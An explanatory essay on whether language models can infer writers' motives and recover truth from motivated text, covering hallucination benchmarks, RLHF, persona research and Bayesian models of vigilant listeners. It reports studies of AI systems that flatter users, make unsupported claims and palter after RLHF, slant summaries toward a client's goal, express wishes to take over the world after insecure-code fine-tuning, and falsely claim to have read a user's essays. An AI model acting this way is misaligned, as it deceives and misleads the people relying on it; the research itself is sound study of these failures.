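The spread shows that a capable model trained on human text doesn't have to guess. Google's models changed a great deal within a year. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the test, 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Post-training is the most likely reason for the drop to 4%, because text prediction alone does little to train a model to decline to answer. The rates can't prove this, since the models also differ in size, original training data and how long they reason before answering.

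A low rate also doesn't mean a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

Results from different tests also can't be compared directly. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither number is comparable with the 59% for the later model, because Artificial Analysis leaves out every question that a model gets right when it calculates its rate.

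More importantly for the supplement buyer, AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can recall facts and admit when it can't. A model could have a 4% rate and still take the seller's survey at face value.

### Rewards for approval

Many questions have no answer key, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. They train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can correct popular myths, but it can also produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them to win approval, whether or not they are right.

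Suppose 60% of raters believe the knuckle myth and prefer answers that repeat it, while 40% prefer the truth. A model that predicts what these people say gives the myth a probability of 60%. A model trained with RLHF to maximise their approval repeats the myth every time, because most of them prefer it. If most raters look the question up first, the same training makes the model tell the truth every time. RLHF can therefore be much better or worse than prediction, depending on what the raters know.

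In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that the problem is built into the training method. Raters tend to reward fluent, complete and confident answers and mark down hesitation, so the model learns to sound reliable whether or not it has grounds for what it says. DeVilling adds that good internal probabilities don't solve this. Suppose a model is 70% sure of each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence is accurate, but if it states every answer flatly, a user who trusts it will be wrong 15 times without warning. That seems right, but DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward, because raters recognise and penalise some falsehoods.

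Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested what happens when raters can't check. They used 1,200 scenarios in a simulated shop, where an assistant knows some or all of the products' features and the customer sees only the prices. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. For the cheapest product, they varied what the assistant knew about the feature that the customer wanted. This is how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it:

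| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed, from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. Its beliefs changed much less than its claims. It hadn't become confused about the products so much as stopped reporting what it knew. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth, and Liang and colleagues measure this with a Bullshit Index:

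$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims. An honest model has an $r$ near 1 and a consistent liar has an $r$ near −1, so both have an index near 0. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs has an index near 1. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29.

The trained assistant also misled customers with true statements. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, as when an adviser praises a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Before RLHF, paltering and unsupported claims did about equal damage to customers' choices. After RLHF, the estimated damage from each use of paltering was nearly twice as high, while the damage from unsupported claims had hardly changed.

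The experiment supports half of the case for post-training. The model kept what it knew, but the training selected the pleasing answer instead of the honest one. The test was also unusually harsh, because the models were small, the reward measured only satisfaction, and the truth would often have disappointed customers. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same training increased paltering and three other kinds of empty or misleading language by only 8 to 10%. A better reward might avoid much of the problem. Liang and colleagues had earlier proposed collecting ratings after simulating how the customer's choice turns out.

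### Judgments that training doesn't cover

Raters and automatic checks can cover only some of the questions a model will face. Laubrock's study also tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had written a German text, a judgment that post-training had apparently neglected.

Probes separated the two kinds of text well, and so did simple classifiers that counted words. But the models' answers barely reflected the difference, and some models ranked the texts backwards. Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. Larger models also had trouble in a pilot study, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote chat messages and later judged who had written them. GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude at most 14%.

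The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training helped with negated statements but hurt here. Laubrock searched the data that OLMo 2's developers had used and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge who wrote a text. This suggests that post-training improves the judgments it includes examples of, though a search of one or two datasets can't establish that.

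Laubrock then tested the idea directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of who had written a news article. The authorship labels were correct in one version and random in another. As before, a score of 0 means chance performance.

| Texts to judge | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | 4.28 | 0.13 |
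| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

A small amount of correct training got the model to use information it already had, even on textbook summaries that looked quite different from the news. But it made the model worse than chance on chat messages, because AI-written chat can't be identified by the same features as AI-written news.

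If judging sellers works in the same way, training a model on supplement ads could help it judge similar ads but mislead it about, say, a charity appeal. Laubrock tested one judgment closer to this problem, whether a hotel review came from a real guest or from someone paid to invent a stay. Post-training made one model better at this and another worse, and changed three others little.

### The same facts in a different light

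Post-trained models can also slant their own answers when someone gives them a reason to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model setups, including versions of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, 160 scenarios in which someone has to make a decision, each with three facts in favour of a choice and three against. Without being told to mislead, the models summarised each set of facts twice, once as a neutral assistant and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more families to join a health plan.

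The models rarely left out unfavourable facts, including 99.6% of them in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in the goal-driven ones. The goal mainly changed the order and the wording. For a pair of facts, one favourable and one unfavourable, it made the favourable one about 11 percentage points more likely to come first, on average. In all 12 setups, the models also described the facts in terms that suited the institution better.

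One neutral summary described a health plan's annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 as high. The version for the enrolment office described it as "just $8,900" and presented the lack of cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". A check that every fact was present and correct would have missed both changes.

Two annotators, comparing pairs of summaries without knowing which was which, noticed at least the larger shifts. They picked the goal-driven summary as giving too favourable an impression in 56% of judgments on the 25 pairs with the most measured distortion, compared with 14% on the 25 pairs with the least.

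JANUS shows that current post-training leaves this slant in place, and that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably removes it. It doesn't show that post-training causes the slant, because it has no base models for comparison. The slant was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones, perhaps because legal writing is usually cautious.

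Giannouris and colleagues found that a simple instruction cut the shift in wording by almost two-thirds. They told two of the models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any of them, while still pursuing the institution's goal. In practice, though, the institution usually writes the instructions, and one that wants more enrolments may have little reason to include this one.

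## Does predicting text already require inferring who wrote it and why?

Giannouris and colleagues told their models which client they were writing for, and the models changed their wording to suit. A base model rarely gets such information. It has to continue a document from its opening, and the best continuation depends on whether a seller, a doctor or an angry customer is writing. Andreas argues that a model trained only to predict text will therefore learn to infer things about the author.

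Andreas adds that the model's rough picture of the author's beliefs and aims then shapes what it writes, much as people's intentions shape what they say.

### A sum over possible authors

Suppose every text has an author $a$, drawn from some set of possible authors. The rules of probability then give

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1 \cdots x_n) = \sum_a p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1 \cdots x_n, a)\; p(a \mid x_1 \cdots x_n)$$

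For each author, the sum multiplies the probability that this author would write $x_{n+1}$ next by the probability that this author wrote the text so far. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

$$p(a \mid x_1 \cdots x_n) \propto p(x_1 \cdots x_n \mid a)\, p(a)$$

An author gains weight by being likely to have written what is already on the page.

Take a memory pill that doesn't work. Informed reviewers, who have read the trials, wrote half of the web pages about it, and sellers wrote the other half. These are invented figures for how often each writes certain things:

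| | Reviewer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Nine out of ten users felt better" | 2% | 18% |
| Goes on with "There was no control group" | 50% | 1% |
| Concludes that the pill works | 5% | 95% |

After the opening line, the odds that a seller is writing are 18 to 2, or 90%. If each author's conclusion doesn't depend on the earlier sentences, the probability that the page will conclude that the pill works is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. One more sentence can reverse this:

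| Text so far | Probability that a seller wrote it | Probability that it concludes the pill works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| "Nine out of ten users felt better." | 90% | 86% |
| "Nine out of ten users felt better. There was no control group." | 15% | 19% |

The equation determines a perfect predictor's probabilities, but not how the predictor arrives at them. As with the reference letters, a model could in principle get them by counting, but for long texts it is much more efficient to keep track of the likely author. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) formalizes a version of this idea, in which a model trained on text from a mixture of simple statistical sources implicitly infers a hidden "concept" behind its prompt.

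Mathematically, then, inferring the author is useful for predicting text but not necessary. Researchers have to examine the internals of real models to find out whether they do it.

### What models learn about authors

Andreas invented an encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. A small neural network learned to predict the articles without being told each author's type. Partway through an article, a probe could recover the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, it wrote statements of that type 89% of the time.

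The encyclopedia contains contradictory claims, so the network had no single consistent account of the world to learn. Instead, it learned which beliefs occur together in the same author.

Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In a 2017 study, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. But praise and complaints are easy to see in a review, while a seller's reason for citing one trial and leaving out nineteen is much less apparent from the text. Andreas accepts that such experiments reveal narrow slices of belief and intention rather than a general ability.

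Andreas also cites prompts that made GPT-3 more truthful on TruthfulQA as a sign that it could simulate an author who wanted to inform. This is weaker evidence, since most of the gain came from noncommittal answers.

Current models are far better at working out who is writing. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), they can identify an author from a single text, more often when they are familiar with the name. They can also imitate the authors they recognise, at least well enough to convince another model.

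Recognising a style is different from knowing what someone believes. Psychologists test the second skill by telling a story in which Sally leaves the room and Anne moves Sally's marble, then asking where Sally will look for it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces how models handle such problems. As it reads, the model copies a reference to a piece of information into two places, and later uses one copy to find the other and retrieve what it needs. This lets it keep a character's outdated belief separate from the facts of the story.

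Some evidence that models infer motives comes from experiments, discussed by Marks and colleagues, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to give insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The model then began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by the sort of character the replies suggest, since a programmer who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the same code no longer suggested a bad motive, and the wider hostility did not appear.

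Other researchers found that training of this kind strengthened an internal feature in GPT-4o, which they called the "toxic persona". Turning the feature up or down changed how badly the model behaved. The same feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in the original training text. These results suggest that models learn about kinds of people by predicting text, and that later training draws on what they learned. They don't prove that the model reasons about motives as a person would, because insecure code and malice may simply occur together in what people write.

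### Authors who tend to be right

If a model can infer what kind of author is writing, it might also infer whether that author is reliable. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this is how models come to tell truth from falsehood. No author in the training data is right about everything, but authors who are usually right may resemble one another, for instance by writing formally and agreeing on certain facts. A model can group them into what the paper calls a truthful persona, and then apply that persona to topics on which it has seen text from only some of them.

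One experiment tested Alpaca, an early open assistant, on questions from TruthfulQA. Using only the model's internal state as it processed a question, a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be true. The probe did modestly better than chance, with a score that peaked at about 65%.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated myths. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut the share to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise it, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

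Another possible explanation is that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false premise, so a model could do well by learning to say "no". On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning cut it to 31%. So there is stronger evidence that a model can learn a general habit of falsehood than that it can learn a general habit of truth.

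Joshi and colleagues also trained a model on invented arithmetic in which they controlled which agents were reliable. Each operator had a correct meaning, such as addition, and an incorrect one, such as subtraction, and each equation named the agent who wrote it. In one version, some agents were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. The model then correctly predicted that a reliable agent would also be right about an operator that agent had not used in the training data. In another version, the training agents were each right about different operators. The model then predicted false answers from the most reliable of the new agents, because that agent most resembled a training agent who had been wrong.

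The persona account therefore depends on honest authors having something in common that dishonest ones lack. A model could mistakenly group a supplement seller who copies the style of a medical journal with the honest authors. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features the real models used, or whether those features are closely related to truth.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way prediction alone can produce such a signal. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that detects which kind of text it has been given will predict the rest better. The paper's very small network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones. This works for pages full of myths, but it would do little with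 a page on which every sentence is accurate and only the selection misleads, since by this measure the page looks truthful.

### Can text alone reveal what people mean?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model cannot properly learn to infer communicative intent from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. Training only on text gives a model the expressions but not the intents. In their view, more text would not fix this, just as a model trained on any amount of Java code, with no examples of the programs running, could not learn what the programs do.

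They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by underwater telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because that answer used to follow messages with similar wording. The islander is the one making sense of these replies. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with a stick, so it has nothing useful to say.

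When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice, which is evidence against using the octopus to judge what a text predictor can do. Bender and Koller argued that more text wouldn't help, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That argument assumes the octopus can only memorise replies, but the experiments above suggest that networks learn something more compact.

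Chatbots' success doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument outright. Many chatbots have learned from images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as from text, and Bender and Koller accept that a system with such extra information could learn some meaning. They also accept that text-only models capture a "reflection" of meaning, which may be fairly close to the partial representations that Andreas describes.

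How detailed the reflection is matters more for judging motives than what we call it. The octopus heard only two people chatting. A language model is also trained on novels, court judgments and exposés, which often report both what someone said and why they said it. These texts provide a lot of evidence about sellers, even though the model has no direct experience of them.

Bender and Koller also warn against confusing a speaker's intent with the truth about the world, because speakers can be mistaken or hiding something. This warning applies to both sides. A model that recovered every intent perfectly would still need to determine which claims are true.

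### Three separate questions

The dispute often runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Does a model have communicative intentions of its own?
- Does it represent the intentions of the people whose text it reads?
- Does it use those intentions to decide what is true?

Philosophers have argued mostly about a model's own intentions. On an influential view that goes back to Grice, words mean something on a given occasion only because someone intends to communicate with them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Developers train them to produce text that scores well, which doesn't require a stable aim of getting a particular idea across. The scores also reflect what past raters liked, whereas someone who intends to communicate is trying to change the mind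 of the present listener.

Some philosophers conclude that chatbot output is meaningless. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* defends this view but allows that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the output. Mallory proposes that the output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a make-believe that users take part in. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, by contrast, hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent that knows, believes and wants things.

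Stone and Stojnić reject the assumption that meaning requires the right intention. In one of their examples, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor means Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch has stopped. The nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time and can fairly claim to have followed the instructions, because the words had a public meaning that differed from what the doctor had in mind. Stone and Stojnić think words get their public meanings from their history and the conventions of the language, and that chatbots can use words with such meanings.

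This also lets them say what was wrong when ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays. ChatGPT hadn't read them, so its statement was false, which was possible only because the statement meant something.

Whichever side is right, we learn little about whether a model can detect a seller's motives. A spam filter has no intentions but can still be good at spotting fraud. Andreas likewise says that the encyclopedia network as a whole is not an agent with communicative intent, because its articles contradict one another. He claims only that the network can represent the authors it imitates.

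Less research has examined whether models use what they infer to decide what is true, and early results are discouraging. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which models distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones with close to chance accuracy and relied on a source's popularity about twice as much as on its reliability.

### Spotting the lie and continuing it

In the pill example, the predictor could have learned that the pill is useless, and the 5% figure for informed reviewers already reflects this. Yet after the opening line, it gives an 86% probability that the text will conclude that the pill works. If it were certain that a seller was writing, that probability would rise to 95%. On a seller's page, inferring the author more accurately makes the predictor assign a higher probability to the false claim.

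Training reinforces this, as it does with the knuckle myth. On sellers' pages, a model that assigns 95% probability to the true conclusion has about fourteen times the loss of one that assigns 95% to the false one. *AI Deception* (2023) states that "[m]imicking text is a different goal than accurately modeling the world."

Joshi and colleagues found signs of this in their arithmetic world. They used probes to read possible answers from the model's internal state just before it answered on behalf of an unreliable agent. The probes recovered the correct answer 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation, and the incorrect answer 96% of the time, compared with 25%. The model seems to have computed both answers and then given the one that suited the agent. If large models do the same, the case for post-training is stronger.

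Larger models show a similar split. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models prompts containing either correct or incorrect worked examples, and read off the models' provisional answers at each stage of processing. In the early stages, the models were almost equally accurate with either kind of example. Past a certain point, the models given incorrect examples became steadily less accurate. Some components in the late stages were copying the false answers from the prompt, and disabling those components reduced the loss of accuracy.

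*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studied models playing historical characters. In the models' internal representations, the difference between falsehoods that people of the period believed and falsehoods they didn't was almost unrelated to the difference between true and false statements. A model can apparently represent whether a character would agree with a statement separately from whether the statement is true.

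That separation may not be dependable enough for developers to ignore what a model writes on the seller's behalf and read its own view directly. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers inside Google's Gemma 3, and made sure that it still worked when the user had asked for the opposite of the truth. Then they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's readings reversed for questions about chakras, so that false answers registered as factual. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero, while on general science it fell only from 99% to 95%.

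In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed, but they hardly moved after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Gemma seems to treat an open fiction differently from a role it is playing, and continuing a seller's page may be closer to playing a role. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the smallest version of Gemma changed little. But the effect grew with model size, so it may persist in better predictors.

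The obvious remedy is to have the model predict what a different author would write, someone honest and well informed. The assistant that users talk to is roughly such an author. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this default character to a direction in a model's internal activity. Marks and colleagues note that the direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. However, a model's position along this direction can drift during an ordinary conversation.

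A model that stays in character as an honest expert is still predicting what such an expert would write. Its predictions are a good guide to the truth about the pill if experts have written about it. If only sellers have, the model has no expert writing to imitate and would have to work out from the sellers' pages what an expert would conclude.

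## How can a listener get from a motivated statement to the truth?

Suppose only sellers have written about the memory pill. By Bayes' rule, what a reader can learn from their pages depends on how likely the sellers would be to write them if the pill worked, and how likely if it didn't.

To estimate these probabilities, the reader needs a model of how speakers choose what to say. In the simplest model, the speaker only wants to help.

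### A helpful speaker

In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Acts model (RSA), which turns Grice's reasoning about conversation into arithmetic. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) illustrates it with a dog owner who says "my pet barks" rather than "my pet is a mammal". Suppose the pet is equally likely to be a dog or an elephant, and the owner can say only one of those two sentences.

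RSA starts with a literal listener, $L_0$, who considers only whether a sentence $u$ is true in a possible world $w$:

$$P_{L_0}(w \mid u) \propto T(u,w)\,P(w)$$

Here $T(u,w)$ is 1 if the sentence is true in that world and 0 if it isn't. The speaker, $S$, prefers sentences that would lead this literal listener to the truth:

$$P_S(u \mid w) \propto \exp\{\beta \ln P_{L_0}(w \mid u)\}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how sharply the speaker chooses. Near 0, the speaker picks almost at random among the true sentences, and at very high values always picks the most informative one. Finally, a pragmatic listener, $L_1$, expects the speaker to behave like this and works back from the sentence to the world:

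$$P_{L_1}(w \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the pet example comes out like this:

| | "My pet barks" | "My pet is a mammal" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief that it's a dog | 100% | 50% |
| How often a dog owner says it | 67% | 33% |
| How often an elephant owner says it | 0% | 100% |
| Pragmatic listener's belief that it's a dog | 100% | 25% |

If a pet could be either a dog or an elephant and its owner calls it a "mammal", a pragmatic listener concludes that it is probably an elephant. The word fits both animals equally well, but a dog owner would usually have been more specific.

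That conclusion depends on the owner wanting to be helpful. A dog owner whose landlord bans dogs might say "mammal" every time. An elephant owner would say it too, so the landlord should stay at 50%.

### A speaker with something to gain

Oktar and colleagues extended RSA to speakers who may care about the listener, themselves or both. If the listener takes an action $a$, such as buying the pill, the listener gets a reward $R_L(a)$ and the speaker gets a reward $R_S(a)$. The speaker weighs the two by benevolence, $\lambda$:

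$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda)R_S(a)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the speaker cares only about the listener, and at $\lambda = 0$ only about the speaker's own reward. The speaker then favours statements that would get a naive listener to do something with a high joint reward:

$$P_S(u \mid R_L, R_S, \lambda) \propto \exp\Big\{\beta \sum_a R_{\text{joint}}(a)\,\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u)\Big\}$$

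Here $\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u)$ is the probability that the naive listener takes action $a$ after hearing $u$. A vigilant listener reverses this calculation to learn about $R_L$, averaging over whatever she doesn't know about the speaker:

$$P(R_L \mid u) \propto P(R_L)\sum_{R_S,\,\lambda} P_S(u \mid R_L, R_S, \lambda)\,P(R_S)\,P(\lambda)$$

A small example with invented numbers shows what the formulas do. Buying the pill is worth +1 to the buyer if it works and −1 if it doesn't, and the buyer starts at 50%. The speaker knows whether it works and can recommend it or stay silent. Silence is worth 0 to everyone. The speaker expects the buyer to follow any recommendation, and $\beta$ is 2. The speaker then recommends the pill with probability

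$$\frac{e^{2R_{\text{joint}}}}{e^{2R_{\text{joint}}} + 1}$$

Compare a friend who earns nothing from the sale ($\lambda = 0.9$) with a seller who earns a commission worth 1 ($\lambda = 0.2$):

| | Friend | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reward if the pill works | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Joint reward if it doesn't | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of recommending a pill that works | 86% | 88% |
| Chance of recommending one that doesn't | 14% | 77% |
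| Buyer's belief after a recommendation | 86% | 53% |
| Buyer's belief after silence | 14% | 34% |

The seller recommends a useless pill almost as often as a good one, so a recommendation hardly changes what the buyer believes about the pill. The buyer learns more when the seller stays silent, which happens less often.

The effect of a commission also depends on how much the speaker cares about the buyer. If the friend earned the same commission, the buyer's belief would fall only from 86% to 84%, because the friend would still mostly care about the buyer. Without a commission, the seller's recommendation would raise the buyer's belief to 60% instead of 53%.

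The example assumes that the speaker knows whether the pill works, so it leaves out competence, which is half of what Sperber and colleagues require of an informant. A kind friend who has only read the seller's page can't give the buyer better evidence than the page. If the buyer treats her as well informed, the buyer's confidence in the seller's claim can rise to 86% because she repeated it.

### How well the formula describes people

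The formula describes how an ideal listener would reason. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tests whether people do the same, in an experiment with 626 American adults who imagined getting advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. For the card, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who earned a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. People trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when the adviser was close to them. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, the formula's predictions closely matched people's average answers, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

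However, a much simpler rule, which subtracts the size of the incentive from the adviser's benevolence, did about as well. Both explained about 32% of the variation in individual answers, so we can't conclude from this experiment that people were doing anything as sophisticated as Bayesian inference.

The two approaches differ when the adviser does well only if the listener does. Suppose the seller earns 1 for each customer the pill helps and pays 1 for each it doesn't. In the small example, the seller would then recommend a good pill 88% of the time and a useless one 12% of the time, so a recommendation would raise the buyer's belief that the pill is good to 88%. That's higher than for the friend, although the seller is still mostly selfish. Under the simple rule, the payment would still be a reason for distrust.

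A second experiment, with 555 people, tested this with arrangements such as a referral bonus that the adviser splits with the new cardholder. This time, people trusted the advice more as the incentive grew. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average answers in all three settings, while the simple rule's correlated negatively, from −0.21 to −0.59. The researchers excluded 83 people who didn't understand that the payoffs were linked, so the result applies to people who grasp the incentives. People could also be switching between simple rules, but they would need something like the formula's logic to know when to switch.

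In an earlier experiment with 77 people, Oktar and colleagues found that a stranger's paid recommendation could push opinion of a card below neutral. The small example can't produce this effect because the seller earns the same for recommending good and bad pills. If only makers of useless pills had to offer a commission, the seller would recommend a useless pill 77% of the time and a good one 60% of the time, and the buyer's belief that a recommended pill is good would fall to 44%.

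Wu and colleagues have since used the same formulas as a standard for language models.

### One true result out of three

So far the speaker has only said "buy it", but sellers usually offer evidence too, and that evidence may be accurate. Suppose a trial succeeds 80% of the time if the pill works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. The seller runs three trials and truthfully describes one success on the product page.

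A reader who takes this at face value assumes it is the result of the only trial, so their belief rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%.

A more careful reader asks how likely the seller was to have at least one success to report. With three trials, that chance is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, if the pill works and 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, if it doesn't. The reader's belief that the pill works then rises only from 50% to 0.992 / (0.992 + 0.784), or 56%. With ten trials, it would stay at about 50%, because almost any seller would have a success whether or not the pill works.

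The 56% figure applies when the page has room for only one result. If the seller could have shown every success but showed only one, the reader can infer that the other two trials failed. Exactly one success in three trials has a probability of 9.6% if the pill works and 43.2% if it doesn't, so the reader's belief that the pill works falls to 18%.

If the reader doesn't know how many trials there were, the seller can hide among honest competitors who ran only one. The same true sentence can therefore support very different conclusions:

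| What the reader assumes | Belief that the pill works |
|---|---|
| The seller ran one trial | 67% |
| The seller ran three and had room for one success | 56% |
| The seller ran one or three, equally likely, and showed every success | 52% |
| The seller ran three and showed every success | 18% |

To choose between these rows, the reader has to know how many trials the seller ran and how many results the seller could have shown, not only that the seller wants orders.

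### When silence gives the seller away

Economists have worked out when a buyer can infer everything a seller is hiding. Suppose an independent laboratory scores each pill from 1 to 5, with every score equally common. A seller can publish the score or withhold it, but can't fake it. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume an average score of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would publish. Buyers would then expect a silent seller to have a 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average among silent sellers to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also publish. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has a 1.

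Milgrom (1981) proved a general version of this result in *Good News and Bad News*. In equilibrium, the buyer's beliefs fit the seller's behaviour and neither side could do better by acting differently. The buyer can't underestimate a product, because its seller would then reveal everything. She can't overestimate one either, because beliefs that fit the seller's behaviour are right on average across all products, and an overestimate of one would require an underestimate of another. The seller therefore ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer.

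In this proof, the buyer learns the truth from a seller as greedy as any other because she assumes the worst about anything the seller withholds.

Milgrom's proof needs strong assumptions, though. The seller can't lie, disclosure costs nothing, and the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom suggested studying cases where nobody can verify how many results a seller has, but did not pursue it. The third row of the table above is such a case. Dishonest sellers benefit there because assuming the worst about missing trials would be unfair to honest sellers, who may have only one trial to show.

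Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few results. In one equilibrium, the seller shows the best ones and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. For the pill, this is the 56% case. A success is the best possible result, so the buyer learns nothing about the two missing trials.

Real buyers also have to be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders revealed private information to receivers when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders had guessed fairly accurately how receivers would react, and those guesses were strongly related to how much they hid.

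### Weak evidence that backfires

In the last row of the table, a favourable result lowers the reader's belief from 50% to 18%. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. For example, a juror may become less convinced of a defendant's guilt when the prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, because a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have presented it.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, derive this by giving the RSA speaker a second goal. The speaker still cares about the true state $w$, but also wants the listener to believe a particular conclusion, $w^*$:

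$$U(u) = \ln P_{L_0}(w \mid u) + \gamma \ln P_{L_0}(w^* \mid u)$$

The larger $\gamma$ is, the more the speaker favours persuasive statements. The speaker probably has strong evidence and will use it if the conclusion is true, but may have only weak evidence if it's false. A listener who knows this can take weak evidence as a sign that the conclusion is false.

One test of the idea was a game in which two contestants could see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One wanted a judge to believe that the sticks' average length was above 5 inches, and the other that it was below. Each could show the judge one stick. If the contestant arguing for above 5 inches shows a 6-inch stick, it literally supports the claim. But if it's the longest of the five, and all lengths are equally common, the average is probably about 4 inches.

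The 723 participants first said which stick they thought each contestant would choose, then acted as the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. As the theory predicts, only these participants believed the contestant's claim less after seeing a weak stick. Their belief fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the others stayed at 50.1. However, the study did not assign these expectations, so some other difference between the two groups could explain part of the gap. Barnett and colleagues' best model also fitted the judgments better than a model with no social reasoning, but the margin was small compared with the uncertainty.

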